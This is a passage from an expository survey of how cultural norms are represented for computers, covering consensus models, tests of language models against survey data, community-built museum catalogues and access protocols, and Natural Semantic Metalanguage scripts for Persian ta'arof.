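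All these versions treat a key as a list of separate answers, so they can say nothing about a question that nobody has asked. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, address this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent words or images. Things with similar meanings or appearances get similar lists. If φₖ is the embedding of item *k* and ω_v is a set of weights for culture *v*, that culture's consensus about the item is

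T(v, k) = φₖ · ω_v

The program uses people's ratings to estimate the weights, the number of cultures, and which culture each person belongs to. If a culture considers apples and pears healthy, the model can estimate its view of plums. In principle, an answer key for ta'arof could cover situations that no interviewer thought of, as long as the embeddings of those situations captured the relevant details, such as who outranks whom.

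Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 sets of ratings, including how funny jokes are, how healthy foods are, how risky activities are and how trustworthy faces look. Allowing several cultures raised the average share of variation explained from 33% to 41%. The best fit for every set had more than one culture, and the average was nearly five. Some of these cultures are tiny. For judgments of how old computer-generated faces look, the model found two cultures, but the reported distribution of raters between them implies that the smaller one contained fewer than 1% of raters.

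The number of cultures found also depends on the rest of the model. In the leadership data, Gürkan and Suchow found six or seven cultures with the full model. When they stopped allowing for some people preferring the ends of the scale and others the middle, they found only one, and the share of variation explained fell only from 35% to 31%. The six or seven cultures didn't match demographic groups. They may reflect real differences in what people expect of a leader, but their number alone is weak evidence of that.

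The model also places each person in exactly one culture, which Gürkan and Suchow recognize as unrealistic. The woman from Alto Adige with both Italian and German habits would have to be assigned to one or the other, whereas CARESSES could treat her as a mixture. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) applied a related model without embeddings to a survey of 2,105 American adults about artificial intelligence, and found four keys, held by groups of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. One group was consistently more favourable towards AI than the others and one was consistently less so, which an average across all respondents would not show.

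### Language models as informants

Researchers can also give a questionnaire to a language model and test whether its answers show the same pattern of agreement as those of a country's people. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) did this for ten countries, using 146 questions in 12 domains from the World Values Survey. It calls the five countries with little ethnic diversity "single-culture" (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and the five with much more "multi-culture" (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States).

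The ten language models were GPT-4o and GPT-OSS 120B from OpenAI, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B from Meta, Phi-3 from Microsoft, and five Qwen models from Alibaba (Qwen 7B, Qwen3 32B, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, 32B and 72B). All are well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model answered every question under six prompts, most of which asked how someone from the country would answer, giving 60 sets of answers per country.

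Pothugunta and Lalor calculated one key from the human answers and another from the models' answers. They measured the proportion of questions on which the two keys match after rounding, and the difference in how much of the variation the first factor explains in each group. A positive difference means the models agree with one another more than the people do. The table gives averages for three domains.

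| Domain | Same answer, multi-culture | Same answer, single-culture | Extra agreement, multi-culture | Extra agreement, single-culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious values | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.167 | +0.176 |
| Happiness and well-being | 0.44 | 0.36 | −0.031 | −0.305 |
| Science and technology | 0.36 | 0.48 | +0.202 | +0.150 |

Pothugunta and Lalor see a different failure in each row. On religious values, the models mostly give the right answer but agree on it more than people do. On happiness, at least in the single-culture countries, the models' answers show no consensus, although people's do. On science and technology, the models agree with one another on answers that usually differ from the human ones. An application that relied on the models would therefore make believers in a country seem more uniform than they are, and would confidently attribute to people views about science that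 they don't hold.

Some of these results may have simpler explanations. The happiness questions are about how often a family has gone without food, medicine, income or shelter, or felt unsafe from crime at home. These are facts about a household, and someone who went hungry last year knows their culture no less well than a neighbour who didn't, so it is doubtful whether the theory applies to these questions. The science questions use a ten-point scale, on which two keys are less likely to match exactly than on the four-point scale used for the corruption questions, where the match was 0.80 and 0.88.

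The extra agreement is also hard to interpret because people and models were doing different tasks. People reported their own views, while most of the prompts asked a model to predict the answer of someone from the country. A thousand Peruvians would probably also agree more if asked what a typical Peruvian would say than if asked for their own views. The theory also requires the 60 sets of answers to be independent, and they aren't, because six come from each model and several of the models are closely related. Their answers can agree because of shared training data, whether or not they are accurate for Peru.

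The scoring is also a problem, because Pothugunta and Lalor ignore the sign of a person's score on the first factor, so someone who consistently takes the opposite view counts as highly competent. This can hide the sharpest disagreements, even though the method was meant to reveal disagreement that averages conceal. Applying this scoring to the Senate votes would make both parties look like experts on a single consensus, and a country deeply divided over religion could likewise appear to agree strongly.

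The findings do not depend on the wording of one prompt. When Pothugunta and Lalor analyzed each prompt separately, the results varied less between prompts than between domains. Larger models generally showed more extra agreement, so greater capability may not solve the problem.

A single model that plays several people can also pass the consensus test easily. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) describes panels of four invented personas for each of 20 countries, who judged 310 moral dilemmas. Qwen2.5-7B played all the personas. Every panel passed, with a first factor typically 23 times as large as the second, and the four personas disagreed on only about 9% of the dilemmas. The panels were coherent, but one model produced all the answers, so their agreement is not evidence that people in those countries share these judgments.

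## Catalogues built from a community's own categories

In cultural consensus theory, a group supplies the answers, but a researcher usually chooses the questions. The CARESSES engineers gave each culture its own probabilities but put every concept into one shared vocabulary. Both approaches can miss a distinction that matters to a community if no outsider thought to include it. Museums have struggled with this problem for decades because their catalogues describe objects whose makers had no say in the descriptions.

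Jim Enote, a farmer from Zuni who became a museum director, recalls finding his grandmother's pots in a museum case when he was a boy (*Jim Enote, Director, A:shiwi A:wan Museum and Heritage Centre, New Mexico*, keynote talk, 2016). The label called them seed jars, but they were water jars. It also left out the meaning of the designs and what he had learned by helping her. She tasted clay to judge whether it would crack, allowed no man or boy near the firing, and tapped each finished pot to hear its voice.

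The wrong name is easy to fix, but the record has no place for the rest. *Digital Museums and Diverse Cultural Knowledges* (Srinivasan, Boast and colleagues, 2009) separates the choice of a museum record's fields, such as "Object Type" or "Dimensions", from the choice of terms permitted in each field. "Water jar" is a new term for an existing field, but the voice of a pot has no field. A cataloguer could mention it in a box for notes, but software could not then sort or compare pots by it.

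Anthropologists call a description emic if it uses the categories that members of the culture use themselves, and etic if it uses an outsider's categories, usually to compare cultures. Hofstede's scores and most museum standards are etic. Srinivasan and colleagues grant that standards let museums share records, spare visitors from learning a new system each time, and help people find an object when they use a different word from the cataloguer's. But people who weren't invited to help write a standard have no say in it, and everyone who uses it inherits the assumptions of those who wrote it.

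### From fieldwork to linked statements

Emic description takes a great deal of an ethnographer's time. Computer scientists have tried to automate most of it, following the steps of cognitive anthropology, which studies culture as shared knowledge:

1. Choose a sample of people likely to share a culture, for instance by job, town or religion.
2. Find out which concepts each person uses and how the person connects them.
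3. Keep only the connections that enough of the sample share.
4. Write these in RDF, a standard for linked statements of the form subject, relation, object.

They tried the method on public safety, with police forces in Australia, the United States and England. Each force counted as one "individual", and its website took the place of interviews. Software downloaded the sites and dropped any force with fewer than 10,000 usable sentences. For each country it kept the 1,000 highest-ranked nouns, then searched for phrases such as "a dog is an animal", which indicate that one concept is a kind of another. The consensus check was a simple count of the forces whose sites yielded the same connection. If vₙ is the number of correct connections that at least *n* forces share, the share of correct connections lost by requiring *n* forces to agree is

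loss(n) = (v₁ − vₙ)/v₁

Before the check, only about 30% of the connections were correct. Requiring at least half the forces to agree removed all the incorrect connections, but also 98% to 99% of the correct ones. The best compromise removed 77% of the correct connections and left a list that was 63% correct. The run took a day on a laptop, though a person would need hours or days more to remove the remaining errors.

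For the English forces the researchers ended up with 131 connections. One of them, in RDF, is

hate_crime rdfs:subClassOf issue

or "hate crime is a kind of issue", which they trace to the forces' duties under the Equality Act 2010. No general dictionary would list that, so the method did pick up something particular to English policing. The yield is small because the method depends on luck. Two forces may both regard hate crime as an issue, but only one may have published a sentence in the right form.

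The study's sources and scoring also reflect insiders' own categories less closely than it intended. A police website contains what a force wants the public to read, which may differ from what officers take for granted among themselves. The researchers used WordNet, a database of English words, and then their own judgment to decide which connections were correct. They reasoned that WordNet and the police share a Western background. No police officer confirmed the categories, and WordNet could not be used in this way for a culture further from its own.

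### Categories on a whiteboard

The direct alternative is to have the community draw up the categories. Srinivasan and Huang (2005), in *Fluid Ontologies for Digital Museums*, call the result a fluid ontology because its users can keep revising it. Srinivasan built the first, Village Voice, with Somali refugees in the Boston area who wanted to record their experiences for one another and for new arrivals. They made short videos, then met several times to watch them. Whenever somebody noticed an issue that mattered to the community, they paused the tape and discussed whether to add it to a diagram on a whiteboard.

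One video showed teenage boys and girls dancing to hip hop at a party. Some participants found the party disrespectful to the Islamic taboo on premarital relationships, while most of the young people argued that one could have such a relationship and still respect Muslim culture. The group added religious tradition, sexuality and generational differences to the diagram and linked them. Participants agreed on which issues were in dispute, so they could record those issues without resolving them. A consensus key would have required choosing one answer or dividing the group in two.

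The diagram became a tree of topics and subtopics. People who uploaded a video ticked the topics that applied, and visitors who selected topics saw a page with the closest matches displayed most brightly. But a link in the tree means only that one topic falls under another, so a program could find the dance video under "generational differences" but could not work out which generation holds which view.

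About 100 community members tried Village Voice and a version that organized the stories by their most frequent words. With the community's tree, they stayed online for 967 seconds on average, compared with 263 for the keyword version, and played three clips instead of one. Srinivasan and Huang conclude that fluid ontologies make people more engaged. But the study compared the tree only with keywords, and a tree drawn by a librarian might have done as well. Srinivasan and Huang also acknowledge that the way a community arrives at its tree is imprecise, and that the tree changes only when people meet to redesign it.

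Their second project, Eventspace, let students in two art and design classes at Harvard post works to a shared collection. Each student could arrange the whole collection in their own way and browse the others' arrangements. The students made 20 to 25 arrangements. This approach allows people to disagree, but a program that has to give one answer must still choose whose arrangement to use.

### Zuni descriptions beside museum descriptions

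Enote's museum, the A:shiwi A:wan Museum and Heritage Center, started from existing catalogues. Its *Collaborations* describes a visit to the Museum of Archaeology and Anthropology in Cambridge, England, where the Zuni delegation found every description of a Zuni object inadequate and many wrong. Enote recalls that when he told the staff of a European university museum that they had misidentified part of their collection, one of them replied that a student had just finished a dissertation on it.

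The Zuni response was Amidolanne ("rainbow"), a database kept at Zuni that brings together records from museums in several countries. By 2014 it covered more than 10,000 items, according to ICT's *Radical New Way to Museum*. It keeps each museum's description and lets Zuni people add corrections and stories in text, audio or video. The Zuni decide which of these to send back to the museums. Zuni people mainly had stories about the objects and accounts of their use to add. Srinivasan, Becvar and colleagues found in *Diverse Knowledges and Contact Zones within the Digital Museum* that museum records lacked both.

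In a Canadian catalogue that several First Nations helped to develop, Srinivasan and colleagues noticed that people who comment on an entry tend to discuss its accuracy instead of the object, so the museum's description still determines what they discuss. The Cambridge museum therefore planned to let partner communities edit the names, descriptions and contexts directly, with an author and date recorded for every change, including the museum's own.

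Amidolanne is probably the most faithful of these catalogues, but it is also the least formal, because the Zuni add their knowledge as free text, audio and video.

### Marriage as a peach and a chalice

The meanings of symbols are easier to compute with if each one is a structured statement. In *Marriage is a Peach and a Chalice*, Sartini, van Erp and Gangemi (2021) built an ontology for recording them this way. The title refers to two symbols of marriage, a peach in Chinese culture and a chalice in Celtic culture.

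An RDF statement holds only two things and the relation between them, so "peach, symbolizes, marriage" has no place for "in China". Sartini and colleagues solve this by treating the symbolic link itself as an entity, to which they can attach as many details as they need. They call the link a simulation, the symbol a simulacrum and its meaning a reality counterpart, terms they take from the philosopher Jean Baudrillard.

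| Simulacrum (symbol) | Reality counterpart (meaning) | Context |
|---|---|---|
| peach | marriage | Chinese |
| chalice | marriage | Celtic |
| owl | death | Hindu, Japanese, Mayan |
| owl | helpful spirits | Siberian |

In the notation of description logic, the central rule is

Simulation ⊑ (= 1 hasSimulacrum.Simulacrum) ⊓ ∃hasRealityCounterpart.RealityCounterpart ⊓ ∃hasContext.Context ⊓ ∃wasDerivedFrom.Source

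Every simulation has exactly one symbol and at least one meaning, context and source. A program can look up what an owl stands for in Siberia, or which symbols stand for marriage in any context. The ontology also separates what a symbol means from what it is supposed to bring about or prevent. In an Arabian context, for example, an agate means a charm and is supposed to bring about healthy blood.

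Sartini and colleagues filled this structure with 41,416 simulations in 323 contexts. About nine-tenths of them come from one book, Steven Olderr's dictionary of symbols. For the Chinese peach, they cite a book on Japanese mythology. They checked 112 simulations by hand and found that the automatic conversion had reproduced the dictionary with about 97% accuracy, but this figure doesn't measure whether the dictionary is right about any culture.

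Each context is also only a name, with no links to broader or narrower contexts like those Cyc's microtheories have, and many entries from another source carry the context "General or Unknown". In a trial study of white roses, Sartini and colleagues found that objects which share the rose's meanings of purity and innocence are mostly white. The query they print for the rose's meanings leaves out context, so we can't tell from the result which cultures this holds for. Still, the structure would suit an emic account. For example, Zuni potters could enter the meanings of their own designs and be named in the source field.

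### Who may know, and when

Some communities restrict who may have certain knowledge. Ara Irititja, an archive for the Pitjantjatjara of Australia, uses kinship, gender, family and territory as its categories, and these also determine who can open each item. The Warumungu of Tennant Creek, in Australia's Northern Territory, helped design a similar archive. Users entered their family and country in a profile, and a group of community members chose the restrictions for each new item. Men could not open women's ritual materials, and only elders could view or edit sacred ones. The system showed a warning before a photograph of someone who had died, since relatives may not want to see the image for a long time.

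That archive grew into Mukurtu, free software that any community can adapt. CIMCC's *Mukurtu Community Guide* (2018) explains that every item belongs to at least one "cultural protocol". Anyone can view items under an open protocol, but only members can view those under a strict one. Suppose a community places a song under two strict protocols and requires both:

may_open(u, song) ↔ member(u, Initiated) ∧ member(u, Women)

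Like the rules for ta'arof, this is a cultural norm expressed in logic, but it is far easier for a machine to apply. People have already made the difficult judgment about who belongs to each group, so the program only has to check a list.

For other conditions, communities can attach Traditional Knowledge (TK) labels, which Creative Commons' *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Data* (2026) describes as a way to embed provenance, protocols and permissions in digital and physical materials. The labels come from Local Contexts, which Jane Anderson and Kimberly Christen developed as a platform in 2010 and which is now a nonprofit. Local Contexts' *TK Seasonal* label marks material that people traditionally hear or use only at a particular time of year, such as songs for a ceremony. Its *TK Attribution* label corrects the names of the people or community behind a work. Each community rewrites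 the standard label text to fit its own case.

The labels work through education instead of law, according to a project description released by the US National Endowment for the Humanities. A seasonal label, for example, tells listeners that a recording is meant for another time of year, but it doesn't stop the recording from playing. Mukurtu's *Using Labels and Notices* states that a label on a collection applies only to the collection's page, not to the items in it. Someone who copies a single song may therefore get no label with it.

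Access rules can also reinforce one side of a dispute within the community. Srinivasan and colleagues note that the Warumungu archive reproduces the community's social structures and may strengthen them. Enote defends traditions meant to protect women and girls, but he complains that some men and boys invoke them to devalue women. A strict protocol blocks access whether a restriction protects women or is being used to devalue them, and a woman who objects cannot argue with the software as she might once have argued with an elder.

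Some Zuni knowledge is not available to the museum at all. Its staff do not share sacred knowledge with people who have not been initiated, and the history of one film helps explain their caution. In 1923 a filmmaker working for the American Museum of Natural History recorded Shalako, a sacred Zuni ceremony, and the Zuni have allowed no filming of their ceremonies since. The film is now digitized and in the public domain, so the Zuni can't withdraw it. In 2013 they agreed with the New York museum to make a new version, with corrected titles and narration in Zuni. They cut scenes that outsiders should not see, including some forbidden even to uninitiated Zuni. The original still circulates, and no protocol can restrict what people have already copied, which is a strong reason not to record sacred knowledge in the first place.

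Enote's doubts extend beyond sacred matters. Young Zuni now learn who they are partly from mistaken online catalogues, and he suggests a "time out" from digital media. He argues that the Zuni are not trying to rescue a vanishing culture and can teach one another face to face. He doesn't criticize communities that choose otherwise. A civil war had scattered the Somali refugees in Boston, so they had good reason to want an archive. But if a community withholds something, a program finds only an empty field, which looks the same as one that nobody has filled in yet.

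### The price of linking

Work of this kind is slow. The School for Advanced Research in Santa Fe reviewed about 1,100 objects with people from Zuni between 2009 and 2015, and then about 600 with people from Acoma Pueblo over about five years. At the Zuni rate, reviewing 10,000 objects would take more than fifty years.

Catalogues built this way are hard to combine. Even the museums whose records went into Amidolanne used systems that could not exchange data, and schemes that follow each community's own categories have even less in common. Translating directly between *n* schemes takes n(n − 1)/2 mappings, while translating each into one common scheme takes *n*. For 20 communities, that is 190 mappings compared with 20. Whoever pays for the work will be drawn to the common scheme, but this again leaves the communities with a vocabulary that somebody else chose.

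Two African projects tried to build catalogues from a community's own categories. In *OntoSOC*, Kaladzavi, Diallo and colleagues (2015) wanted Cameroonian communities to describe their own activities instead of relying on outside analysis. Yet six of the seven top-level classes (community, individual, activity, resource, regulations and role) come from the activity theory of the Finnish researcher Yrjö Engeström, and the seventh is locality. The researchers also matched their concepts to international vocabularies such as Schema.org, which search engines use. They tested the scheme on a cultural event, the building of a rural library and a holiday football tournament, and concede that three cases are far from representative. The scheme defines an "activity" as any event that a community organizes, which suits a tournament well. It applies the same definition to ceremonies, though the people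 who hold a ceremony should decide whether it fits.

*Ontologies-based Architecture for Sociocultural Knowledge Co-Construction Systems* (Kaladzavi, Diallo and colleagues, 2018) describes a wiki for African communities, and mentions that Wikipedia had called an African mountain a hill. On the new wiki, people who live near the mountain could correct the word. But they would annotate their page with ready-made categories, which the designers had aligned with Schema.org and with DBpedia, a structured version of Wikipedia.

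Srinivasan and colleagues doubt that any common scheme could be adequate. They hold that communities have "incommensurable" ways of knowing, so their descriptions differ in more than how they word the same facts. Enote came to a similar view after trying for years to bring science and Zuni knowledge together. He now thinks people should learn across the two systems without combining them.

Linking two catalogues doesn't require combining them, though. *Digital Museums in the 21st Century* (Gibson and Kahn, 2016) suggests treating online catalogues as boundary objects, which different groups can share while each understands them in its own way. *The Power to Structure* (Canning, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a Canadian linked-data project that treats its categories as starting points for investigation rather than as fixed. Mukurtu puts the idea into practice by placing fields for cultural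 narrative and traditional knowledge next to those of Dublin Core, a widely used standard with entries such as title, creator and date (UCLA, *Mukurtu*).

For the pots of Enote's grandmother, a partial mapping could state that a museum record and a Zuni record concern the same object, and could match their dates and dimensions, without finding an equivalent for "seed jar". Each classification would have to stay in its own context, as in Cyc, or a program would conclude that the pot is both a seed jar and a water jar. The mapping would be enough to find every Zuni pot of a certain age in all the partner museums, but not to compare what potters in different cultures care about, because details that only Zuni records include, such as the voice of a pot, would have no counterpart elsewhere.

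## Cultural scripts: paraphrasing norms in a small set of universal words

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard believe that every language has words for the same few dozen simple meanings. Wierzbicka began developing the idea in Warsaw in the early 1970s and continued at the Australian National University. Goddard, of Griffith University, became her main collaborator. They call these meanings, together with a simple grammar for combining them, the Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM). If they are right, people can translate a description written in NSM into any language without bringing in assumptions from English.

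### The words and the grammar

Wierzbicka and Goddard call the simple meanings semantic primes, since in their view nothing simpler could define them. The current list has 65, including:

- people and things: I, you, someone, people, something, body
- mind: think, know, want, feel, see, hear
- evaluation: good, bad
- speech: say, words, true
- events: do, happen, move
- time and place: now, before, after, a short time, here, above, below, near
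- logic: not, maybe, can, because, if

A prime is one meaning of a word. Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* that "above" is a prime in "the sky is above the ground" but not in "I am above this work". The grammar specifies what each prime combines with. "Say", for example, can take a person addressed and a topic.

An explication is a paraphrase of a word in primes. For instance, to break something is to do something to it so that, in one moment, something happens to it and afterwards it is no longer one thing. Ideally, the explication can replace the word in any sentence without changing the meaning. Some explications would be extremely long in primes alone, so analysts also allow "semantic molecules", more complex words such as "child" that they explicate separately.

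A cultural script describes a norm, value or belief using a small set of universal words. *Cultural scripts* (Goddard and Wierzbicka, 2004) presents this as a technique for making a culture's norms, values and beliefs clear to both insiders and outsiders.

### A Malay belief and a Japanese obligation

The Malay word *balasan* comes from a verb meaning "to return", and Goddard, in *Ethnopragmatics*, translates it roughly as "return in kind". His script for the moral belief behind the word opens with the frame "people think like this", followed by two lines: good things will happen to a person who does good things, and bad things will happen to a person who does bad things.

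This shows what an English translation would distort, though it doesn't fully define the noun. "Reward" fits only the first line and "retribution" only the second, and both suggest that somebody delivers the return. Goddard's script leaves open whether anyone does, so the return may come from other people, from an unexplained event that believers attribute to God, or only in the afterlife.

Griffith University's *What are cultural scripts?* gives a script for the Japanese practice that English speakers call apologizing. After the opening frame, the script describes a situation in which something bad happens to someone because I did something. It then states that I have to say, in effect, that I feel something bad because of this, and it spells out "have to" as "can't not". The script ends with an obligation to do something about it.

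In English, apologizing usually implies "I did something bad to you". The Japanese script has no such line, and Griffith University considers the implication inappropriate there. Under the Japanese script, someone who suggests a walk on which a friend sprains an ankle should apologize, even though suggesting a walk is not wrong. A system that stored the norm as "Japanese people apologize often" might infer that they often admit fault.

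Scripts can also describe English-speaking cultures, whose customs researchers often treat as the neutral standard. One script, connected with the value of freedom, holds that it is good if people can think they are doing something because they want to. A more specific norm, written in the same notation, discourages telling people that you want them to do something and expect them to do it because you want it. Singapore English has neither script, according to research that Goddard cites, so speakers of the same language can have different norms.

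Goddard also compares this approach with Hofstede's scores, on which Malaysia had the highest power distance of 53 countries and regions. He objects that Malays do not usually talk about social relationships in terms of power (*kuasa*). Their key word is *hormat*, roughly "respect".

### A script for ta'arof

NSM Approach, an online bibliography, summarizes two studies of ta'arof by Rahman Sahragard, from 2000 and 2004. He identified five components: politeness, respect, humility, hospitality, and *rudarbaayesti*, or restraint about one's own wishes in front of others. He wrote explications for each component and for ta'arof as a whole.

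The following script is only an illustration, and covers no more than offers and replies:

people think like this:

1. when someone says to me: "I want to do something good for you", it is good if I say: "I don't want this"
2. after this, it is good if this someone says the same thing to me
3. if this someone says the same thing, after this I can say: "I want this"
4. when people say things like this, maybe it is true, maybe it is not true
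5. if people say things like this, other people can feel something good because of it

Under the first line the guest should refuse, under the second the host should insist, and under the third the guest may accept. The fourth is needed because the English words "offer" and "refuse" suggest that the host is willing and the guest is not. "Insincere offer" would be no better because it suggests deceit, but the aunt's ritual invitations in Koutlaki's example expressed real affection. The fifth line is meant to allow for this, but it is a weak substitute for Koutlaki's own account, in which Persian face consists of pride and honour. "Be polite" would also be a poor summary, because Gohari Sadr and colleagues found that replies rated polite by standard measures often violate ta'arof.

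Like the logical rule for ta'arof, the script needs an exception for rank. A Korean script that Goddard reproduces describes respected old people as "people above me", and Korean uses "above" and "below" for rank. But this sense of "above" is metaphorical and doesn't count as a prime. Readers whose language doesn't use height for rank would have to learn the metaphor before they could understand the script.

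The fourth line says that words alone aren't enough to tell what a speaker wants, but the script doesn't explain how to find out. The rules in Cyc have the same gap.

### What a program can do with a script

A script is a formal representation in a limited sense, because it has a fixed vocabulary and rules for combining the words. A program can therefore check whether a text follows both and compare two texts line by line. The frame "people think like this" resembles Cyc's ist(c, p), because it attributes a belief to a group without asserting it as fact.

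Comparing explications can yield predictions. Baartmans and colleagues compare published explications of "ill" and "sick" and find that the one for "ill" includes "not a short time". If that is correct, "ill" should occur less often than "sick" near expressions for short periods, and a program could test this on a large collection of text.

However, NSM has no rules of inference. A person who has read the script above concludes that a guest who is offered tea should decline, but NSM includes no method for a program to draw this conclusion. Primes such as "if" and "because" have no definitions because their meaning is supposed to be self-evident, but it is self-evident only to someone who already speaks a language. Baartmans and colleagues mention an earlier project that encoded NSM texts in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. A Prolog program can draw conclusions, but a programmer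 first has to decide what follows from each prime.

Griffith University acknowledges that some cultural scripts compete and some take priority over others, but the notation has no weights to show how strongly a group holds each one. Nobody knows how many scripts it would take to describe a society, though Griffith University expects the number to be large.

It is also unclear how many people share a script. Goddard leaves open whether the frame should be "people think like this", "many people think like this" or "people know that many people think like this". The last is closest to his claim that even people who reject a script are familiar with it. Griffith University likewise describes scripts as rules for interpreting and evaluating behaviour, which individuals may follow, defy or play with.

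Young Iranians who complain about ta'arof are therefore not evidence against a script for it. This is reasonable, but it means that observing behavior can hardly refute a script. A better test would be to translate each line, ask members of the group whether people there think this way, and apply cultural consensus theory to their answers. NSM suits this test well because its lines are short and informants can understand them.

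### Are the words universal, and would two analysts agree?

By the time of *Ethnopragmatics*, researchers had studied the whole metalanguage in detail in nine languages, including Malay, Lao and East Cree. Baartmans and colleagues count over 90 languages with evidence for the primes. Sahragard found 38 Persian equivalents in his thesis, and NSM Approach notes that he later described finding them as "unproblematic".

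The list of primes has been less stable. Wierzbicka proposed 14 in 1972, and "mine" has since replaced "have", which was in Goddard's table. Revising a hypothesis is normal, but it is awkward for a theory of indefinable meanings because researchers have to rewrite any explication that contains a rejected prime.

Persian also shows how hard it can be to isolate a prime, because it has two words for "you", the informal *tu* and the formal *shoma*. Shabani, Malmir and Salehizadeh (2019) argue in *A Contrastive Analysis of Persian and English Compliment, Request, and Invitation Patterns* that the words differ in use, not meaning, so "you" can still be a prime. But ta'arof depends on such differences, and anyone translating the script above into Persian has to choose a level of formality that the prime does not contain.

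Languages could have much in common without sharing a word list. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) explains common features of meaning by how easy they are to learn and how efficiently they let people communicate. Its examples include colour terms and quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"). Universals of this kind limit what words can mean, but don't require every language to have a word for "want".

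Even if the primes are universal, two analysts may use them to write different scripts for the same custom. There is no strict procedure for writing explications, and according to Baartmans and colleagues an expert may spend weeks or months on one. A Korean script for how people think about rank originally opened with a line saying that it is good to think about people in this way. Goddard removed the line because it presented the content as a recommendation instead of a social reality, so whether it is included determines whether the script describes a norm or a worldview.

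The published analyses of ta'arof differ much more. Sahragard's components are mostly virtues, while Shabani and colleagues emphasize concealment. They asked 21 master's students what they would say if they unexpectedly met a friend outside their house at lunchtime. Most would invite the friend in and say that lunch was ready. The resulting script has three parts: I want you to do something, I'm sure you won't, and I can't let you know what I feel, think and want, because you would feel bad towards me.

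"Sure" and "let" are not primes. The first part of the script also treats what the speaker merely says as what the speaker wants. The students had been told that they weren't prepared for guests, so the question supplied the reluctance the script describes. Koutlaki's aunt would need a different script.

For English, Shabani and colleagues relied on plays and on Wierzbicka's earlier work. They conclude that English speakers accept self-praise, partly because a character in a 1955 play replies that he is "terribly smart" when someone calls him the smartest man they have met. Many English speakers would suspect that the reply is ironic. The simple vocabulary did not prevent this mistake, though it makes such mistakes easy to spot.

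Critics have accused the school of using evidence unsystematically. Goddard concedes that analysts risk choosing evidence selectively, but replies that no fixed list would suit every language. He suggests looking at key words, proverbs, greetings, forms of address and several other kinds of usage. This gives analysts more evidence to check a script against, but no rule for choosing between two scripts that both fit.

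Paraphrase can capture some fine differences. English and Malay speakers both avoid hurting people's feelings, but Goddard's Malay script adds that it is good to think for some time before speaking. More concrete words are harder to paraphrase. *Cultural semantics of the 'salt' word in Persian* (2022) distinguishes three senses of *namak*, "salt". Iranians also use the word for qualities of a person's face, words or hands, and it is connected with hospitality. An explication can spell out those connections, but the longer it gets, the more it resembles an ethnographer's prose account.

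### Training language models to write explications

Baartmans and colleagues tried to speed up this slow work with DeepNSM, a pair of language models trained to write explications. The researchers started with 88,078 word senses from WordNet, a database of English words. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write more than 440,000 candidate explications from example sentences, then scored each one automatically.

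The first measure, legality, is the extent to which an explication keeps to the primes:

legality = 10 × (primes − molecules) / total words

The second, substitutability, tests whether the explication captures the word's meaning. A language model reads an ambiguous passage *x* from which the word *w* is missing, first without the explication *e* and then with it. The basic score is the increase in the log-probability that the model assigns to the right word:

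gain = log p(w | x, e) − log p(w | x)

The substitutability score goes up if removing the explication's last lines makes the word harder to guess, which suggests that those lines were useful. It goes down if removing other sentences from the passage makes the word harder to guess, which suggests that the explication left something out. Three models guess the word, and the researchers average the results. The overall score is twice the sum of legality and substitutability, or zero if the explication contains the word it explains.

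Fewer than 15% of the candidates reached the required score of 35. The researchers kept at most two explications per word sense, which left about 44,000. They used 43,000 of these to fine-tune (further train) two of Meta's Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, and then compared the two with other models on 149 new words.

| Source of the paraphrase | Overall score | Legality | Substitutability | Circular |
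|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet definitions | 13.4 | −4.7 | 12.14 | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.1 | −0.4 | 6.82 | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 | 2.3 | 7.86 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.2 | 5.1 | 6.40 | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.9 | 4.6 | 6.95 | 1.3% |
| DeepNSM 1B | 23.2 | 5.1 | 7.02 | 5.4% |
| DeepNSM 8B | 24.6 | 5.4 | 7.34 | 3.3% |

Both DeepNSM models beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which were far larger but are now outdated. Part of the lead may come from the scoring, since the researchers chose the training examples with the same measure they used in the final test. An 8B model trained on unfiltered examples scored 22.2, the same as Gemini, which had written them. In a blind ranking, a more independent check, people gave DeepNSM 8B a modest lead, putting it first 33% of the time and GPT-4o 28%.

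Ordinary dictionary definitions scored highest on substitutability by a wide margin, and Llama 3.1 8B without fine-tuning also scored higher than DeepNSM. Baartmans and colleagues call these results misleading because such paraphrases use few primes and often repeat the target word, but Llama 3.1 8B repeated it less often than DeepNSM 8B did. More likely, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to say exactly what a word means, so using only primes makes paraphrases less precise.

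In return, the explications should be easier to translate. Baartmans and colleagues used Google Translate to put them into Alur, Kinyarwanda, Dzongkha, Dinka and Abkhaz and back into English, then used BLEU to measure how much of the original wording remained. For Kinyarwanda, WordNet definitions scored 35.1 and DeepNSM 1B's explications scored 56.9. DeepNSM 8B's explications scored higher than the definitions in all five languages. But common words may come back unchanged even when the intermediate translation is wrong or hard to understand, and only speakers of those languages could tell.

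Legality has a similar weakness, because counting words can't show whether "above" is meant spatially or whether a sentence makes sense. Gemini's explication of "rough" used mostly primes but included a confusing remark about things not being above or below a part of the body. Baartmans and colleagues advise having a person check such explications before anyone relies on them. Their test words are all English, and the models learned to explain words, not norms, so Persian speakers would still need to write or correct a script for ta'arof.

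## CultureBank and TaarofBench: norms as structured records drawn from text and from native speakers

An expert may spend weeks on one explication, and Cyc's staff spent decades writing statements by hand. But people already describe customs on websites and in comment threads, and in the 2020s researchers began to collect norms from this text automatically. A program searches for claims about a group, merges those that mean the same thing, and stores the result. CultureBank contains about 23,000 records that language models extracted from TikTok and Reddit. TaarofBench, which tests language models on ta'arof, is much narrower, with 450 situations.

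### CANDLE: a sentence for each custom

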